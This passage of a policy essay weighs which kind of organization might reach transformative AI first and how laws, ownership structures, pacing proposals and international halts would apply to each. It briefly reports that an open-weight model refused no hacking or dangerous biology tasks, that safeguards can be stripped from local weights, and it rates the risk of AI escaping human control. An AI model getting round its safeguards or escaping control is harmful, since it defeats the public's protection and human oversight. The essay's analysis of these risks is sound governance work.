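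The US government can also act much more forcefully. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This is a strong power over a company that depends on sales, but taking a model off the market doesn't by itself stop the company from using it for its own research.

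A draft federal bill from June, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to regulating the research itself. It would make frontier developers hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risks. Transformer reported that the draft gave nobody the power to enforce the auditors' advice, though an aide to one sponsor said the final bill would. In return, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called the bill unlikely to pass.

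One of the state laws at stake, California's SB 53 of 2025, may not cover a newcomer, because its main duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it would be exempt from these duties even if it had the strongest model in the world. Anthropic would have been exempt in 2025, because its 2024 revenue was $386 million.

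The revenue test exempts small firms from paperwork, which is reasonable if only rich companies can build dangerous systems. Smaller developers above the computing threshold still have to report serious safety incidents. But a laboratory whose new idea needed much less computing power could fall below both the revenue and computing thresholds.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because most safety rules assume that the developer controls access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own hosted service, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computers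 can remove them. Closed models also have weak safeguards, and testers have found hundreds of ways around those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can fix the flaws afterwards.

The White House's testing framework reportedly leaves out open models so far. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking or biological weapons, so they don't fill the gap. The policies that still work after an open model is released act on something other than the model. For example, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three leading laboratories, have asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would make it harder to build a biological weapon with any model's help.

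Most of these tools also wouldn't apply to a government-led project. A state law generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, and a government laboratory has no shareholders or customers. The remaining checks are constitutional, such as the courts and Congress's control of the budget, and secrecy can weaken both. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Rules on who must be told about a secret AI project, and limits on what the government may do with the system, would therefore matter more than any audit of a company. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would set some of these limits by barring the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

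### Who controls a private laboratory

"Private company" also covers very different arrangements. Fortune described Anthropic's in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could change it.

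OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, since it restructured in October 2025. The Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and replace directors, but the public doesn't elect the Foundation's own board. In June 2026 OpenAI's Joshua Achiam drew a lot of criticism for arguing that the public already owns about 26% of the company through the Foundation. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company in which a few people hold a controlling stake.

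The differences between the companies affect which policies would work. Senator Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold 50% of each company's stock. If all of Anthropic's other shares carried equal votes, a fund with half of them would have about a quarter of the votes on most matters, and the founders could outvote it. The fund would share in the profits but couldn't stop a training run. State attorneys general have more say over OpenAI than over the other two companies because they supervise charities.

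Anthropic's structure also affects how far outsiders can rely on its promises. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model. Shareholders couldn't vote down the delay or stop the company from abandoning it.

### If companies lead

One prominent proposal would keep AI development in private hands. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the current situation already roughly fits this model, so much of his practical advice is to resist nationalization.

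The argument relies on property and company law, which have existed for a long time, while an international AI agency would take years to set up. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Rival countries could share in the profits and have some say, which might make them slightly less desperate to win a race. A company could make a seizure harder still by putting data centers abroad, or by giving foreign governments keys that a set number of them must use to keep the machines running.

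Bostrom also disputes that a national project would be fairer. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they all had an equal stake in a project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

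Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give people power over it. Anthropic moved closer to Bostrom's model when it went public in November 2026, but seven people hold most of the votes on most questions. Bostrom's own example includes founder shares with a thousand votes each, although ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

The plan relies on buying shares, so it depends heavily on what kind of organization reaches transformative AI first. If a government-led project wins, there may be no shares to buy. Ordinary investors could not buy into a closely held newcomer. Shares in an open-weight developer might be worth little, because other companies could run the same system and compete for its profits. In one version of the plan, the government would also pick a single company, subsidize it and hinder its competitors, which would help make the forecast of a private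 winner come true.

### A national project or a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes the opposite view of the present situation. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or regimes locked in |
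|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgments, but they help show where an attribute forecast matters. The team rates both a national project and lightly regulated companies "high" for loss of control, meaning that the AI escapes human direction. Someone who worries mostly about that, and accepts the ratings, has little reason to care whether a state or a company comes first. The ratings favor the national project on terrorism and the companies on war, so someone who worries mostly about either of those risks has more reason to care.

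The institute wants governments to build and eventually use an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. A halt has to bind every kind of developer, so it depends less on predicting which kind will reach transformative AI first, but it does depend on being able to find them. The agenda proposes monitoring specialized chips, which would work well for giant data centers but badly for a newcomer whose method needed few chips. A country that joined the halt would also have to let others inspect its secret projects.

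### If the present leaders stay ahead

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing them all together.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

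Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. They argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, and laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

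Anthropic has begun to slow its AI development on a small scale. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effects. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the project's forecasting model slightly understates this effect. If the 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by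 three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and got similar results for superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than one wait because the wait repeats with each new generation of models. But researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so each wait delays them by less than its full length. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the 14-day promise as far too small and assumes six more generations before a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

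These proposals work only if the companies that slow down stay ahead of those that don't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months, a five-month delay would cut it to four. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay would instead put the Americans 3 to 15 months behind, assuming Chinese developers kept their old speed. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

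Amodei would seek cooperation with China on safety and keep restricting its access to chips. He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The two disagree about both China and how much time safety needs.

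A newcomer could upset the plan in the same way. A voluntary agreement among today's leaders wouldn't bind a company that their former employees start next year, but a law could if it defined frontier models by their abilities and applied whether or not the company had revenue. Amodei also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That would let a state cover developers that Congress had overlooked.

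The leading companies also have an interest in rules that keep them ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is currently winning. Amodei accepts that being ahead lets Anthropic raise safety standards more effectively but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz adds that racing to lead encourages others to race. Still, if Anthropic alone delays, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, and the first developer could then be a different company but the same type of organization.

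### The case against relying on a forecast

The forecasts may be too uncertain to guide policy. In the worked example of a forecast split by date, changing only the timing lowered the chance that today's leaders are first from 74% to 43%. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts on this kind of question. A government that built its whole policy around one type of developer could have no useful powers if the forecast were wrong.

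A better approach might be to choose policies that work for every type of organization. For example, Stix and colleagues propose rules for systems that a developer uses only internally, including limits on who may use them, a board to oversee them, and reports to company staff with clearance and to the relevant government agencies. They note that many concerns about internal use would remain if companies merged with a government project or came under partial state control. Their review of more than 20 legal texts found that "deploy" could usually include internal use, so some existing rules may already apply. But someone would still have to enforce them, and a regulator that can inspect Anthropic may have no right to enter a military laboratory. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who ran the government workshop, likewise advise preparing for both private and government-led development.

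A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose China would start a state project only if it thought the chance of an American one was above 30%, and the United States would respond to a Chinese project by starting its own. A published forecast of 20% would prompt neither project. A forecast of 40% would prompt both, and would later look more accurate than the 20% forecast, even if neither country would have acted without it.

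The danger that forecasting a race will help start one is real but easy to exaggerate. A mistaken belief about Germany drove the Manhattan Project, but that belief came from scientists and officials during a war. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission publicly urged Congress to fund an AGI project, and two years later neither country has announced one. Forecasters can reduce the risk by stating their conditions. A government that reads "a race is likely if either side starts a secret project" learns how to avoid a race, while an unconditional "there will be a race" only gives it a reason to start early. Warnings can also prevent the outcomes they describe. Bostrom wants political leaders to promise not to nationalize AI companies because they may be tempted to.

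### When a forecast changes the best choice

A government that refuses to forecast still favors some answers through its budgets and laws. Those choices amount to attribute forecasts, even if nobody gave a number. SB 53's revenue test assumes that the dangerous developers will be rich, the White House's framework assumes that they will keep their models closed, and the September accord assumes that they will be among six companies.

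An example shows when the probabilities matter. Suppose a government can adopt only one of three policies. An agreement with today's three leading developers is worth 10 points if one of them comes first and nothing otherwise. A law covering all private developers of closed models is worth 8 points if any of them, including the three leaders, comes first. It is worth less than the agreement because its inspectors have more companies to watch. A general policy is worth 8 points whoever comes first. The table multiplies these invented values by the probabilities from two rows of the earlier timing table.

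| Policy | Leaders 67%, other private companies 12% | Leaders 52%, other private companies 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three leaders | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Law for private developers of closed models | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| General policy | 8 | 8 |

If the general policy isn't available, the choice between the other two depends on the forecast. The agreement is better if transformative AI probably comes soon, and the law is better if it probably comes later. If the general policy is available, it is best in both columns, and the agreement would be better only if the leaders' chance exceeded 80%. But general policies often lose some value by covering every type. If that reduced this policy's value to 6, the agreement would be best in the first column and the general policy in the second, so the choice would again depend on the forecast.

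Preparations that take little effort require even less precise forecasts. Suppose rules were written now for a possible government-led project, covering who must know about it and what officials may do with the system. If writing the rules takes effort equivalent to 1 point of harm, and they would prevent 20 points if the project happened, they are worth writing whenever the project's probability is above 5%. Forecasters who put that probability at 13% and 34% should therefore both favor writing them.
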